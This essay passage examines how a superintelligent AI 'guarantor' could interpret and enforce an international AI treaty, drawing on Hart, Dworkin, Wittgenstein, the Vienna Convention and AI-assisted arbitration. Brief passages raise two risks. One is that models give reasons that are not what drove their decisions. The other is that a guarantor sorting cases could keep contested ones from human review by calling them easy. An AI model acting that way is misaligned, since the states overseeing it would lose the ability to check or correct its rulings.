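Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher and Hart's best-known critic, thought that hard cases nearly always have a right answer. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law, so the judges were applying the law even though no rule covered the case.

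Dworkin held that a judge finds the right answer by looking for the principles that best fit past decisions and best justify them morally. This could take more learning and patience than any human has, so he imagined an ideal judge called Hercules. A superintelligent guarantor is the closest thing to Hercules that anyone has seriously proposed building. If Dworkin was right, it might discover the answer to a hard case, whereas on Hart's view it would have to choose one.

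A guarantor that followed Dworkin's theory would reach its answers through moral and political reasoning, so it would not be the neutral clerk its supporters want. The theory also fits best where a community has a long legal history and some shared principles. The United States and China might accept the same cap on AI training for different reasons, and the principle that best justified the cap might be acceptable to only one of them.

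The parties would also struggle to check the result. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that models can write persuasive legal opinions without doing the reasoning that would justify them. A superintelligence could presumably write a convincing opinion for either side.

Dworkin's view does suggest that much abler readers could leave less to judgment, since they might agree on some questions that divide human lawyers. The parties could test for such agreement before they sign. The United States and China, for example, could each build an AI system, give both systems the same 10,000 invented disputes, and add a clause wherever the answers differed. Rizner similarly recommends that lawyers check important legal advice across several models. Agreement between the two systems would be encouraging, though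 less so if both had been trained on the same books and court records.

### Rules for reading the rules

The parties could also tell the guarantor how to interpret the treaty, but it would then have to interpret those instructions. Hart thought that rules of interpretation reduce uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they contain general words too. If the treaty says to resolve doubts "in light of its purpose", the parties may disagree about the purpose. A second clause defining the purpose would also need interpreting, as would any clause added to explain that one.

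Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can offer another rule to explain the first, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too.

In practice almost everyone writes 1,002. Wittgenstein answered that people learn to follow rules through training and correction, and do not need a further interpretation at every step. This shared practice ends the regress in most cases. Nobody needs a theory of language to count the days an oven is overdue, or to sanction a state whose minister signed an order to break the training cap. Much of ordinary law works this way, and an AI trained on human writing would share much of the practice.

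But the reply works only where competent readers already agree. The judges in the Triple Point case shared a legal training and still disagreed about "negligence". A new treaty on AI would have even less established practice to guide its readers. The guarantor's own rulings would supply some, and after a hundred cases every state might know exactly what the guarantor counts as a training run. Later rulings would follow that practice, but the guarantor would have created it through its choices in the early cases.

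Hart distinguished a game with a scoring rule from a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. In the first, the scorer's decision may be final, but the players can still say that the scorer got it wrong. A guarantor that nobody could overrule or correct might gradually turn a treaty into the second kind of game.

AI developers face a similar choice between rules and judgment. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models moved from a list of principles towards judgment guided by explanations, while keeping some firm rules.

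### Two routes for treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two complementary ways for AI agents to interpret the treaties that bind them. The agents could apply the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or states could write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal or similar body.

Under the Vienna Convention, adopted in 1969, readers interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take account of how the parties have since applied it. If the meaning is still ambiguous, or the result would be absurd, they may turn to the negotiating record. States know these rules well, and courts have applied them for decades, so an AI would have many examples to learn from.

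But the Convention does not rank ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The MIRI draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence favours treating the split training as one run. The context is ambiguous, because the draft's ban on splitting chip clusters might show either that the drafters opposed splitting in general or that they deliberately left out training runs. In the Kyoto case, too, the enforcement branch relied on ordinary meaning while Croatia appealed to purpose.

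The parties could also settle in advance who bears the risk of an unclear text. They might agree that when a text has two plausible readings, the guarantor must apply the one with the lighter sanction. In the case of the split training, neither state would then lose any chips. The guarantor would still have to decide which readings were plausible, and companies would have a reason to design projects that were arguably lawful.

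Another special rule could name the AI system that reads the terms. Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI consider specifying a "model of record" beforehand. This would stop each state from picking a model that favours its side, or rewording the question until it gets the answer it wants. The parties would also need to agree on when to replace the model. If they kept it for thirty years, it might lack information about new technology, and if they updated it, a reading that a state had relied on could suddenly change.

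A named tribunal would give the guarantor something definite to predict. Suppose A and B appoint three judges, who hear one dispute in twenty, chosen at random. The guarantor must settle the other nineteen as it expects the judges would. Before each hearing, the guarantor records its forecast of the ruling, so the parties can see how often it is right. The judges would make the contested choices, and the guarantor would extend them to similar cases. This would work much better for frequent small disputes, such as disputes over late reports, than for a rare and grave one, because the parties would have few earlier rulings to test the guarantor's forecasts against.

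### A human signature

The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for resolving disputes, already offers a service in which an AI reads the case and a human decides it. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the service handles commercial and construction disputes between two parties when the evidence consists only of documents. Both sides must opt in. The process works like this:

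1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and check the AI's summaries of them.
2. The AI summarises the whole case and its key issues, and the parties comment on the case summary.
3. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award.

The American Arbitration Association reports that early construction cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, which the association published in June 2026, calls the human role "central" because an AI lacks professional responsibility and institutional accountability.

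The parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed. If arbitrators adopt nearly every draft, the AI will in practice choose between competing readings of the terms, even though a human signs each award.

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the sole arbitrator had relied on AI and every legal citation in the award was invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the question was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose.

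Parties who deliberately choose an AI arbitrator might therefore be in a different position. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the main US statute on arbitration lets parties choose one. As with the restaurant's retired chef, their consent would authorise the AI's choices, but the AI would still have choices to make.

Posner said in his lecture that he wanted "a human to flip the coin" in close cases, because people could then argue about the result. States might want the same for the rulings that matter most to them, but a human reviewing a superintelligence's draft would add nothing by always accepting it and might introduce a mistake by changing it. Human review makes most sense where competent readers could disagree, because greater skill may not settle those cases.

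The guarantor could decide the easy cases and send the contested ones to the tribunal, but someone would have to sort them. If the guarantor sorted them, it could keep a contested case by calling it easy. Letting either state demand a human ruling would prevent this, but a state in breach could then delay every sanction by demanding one.
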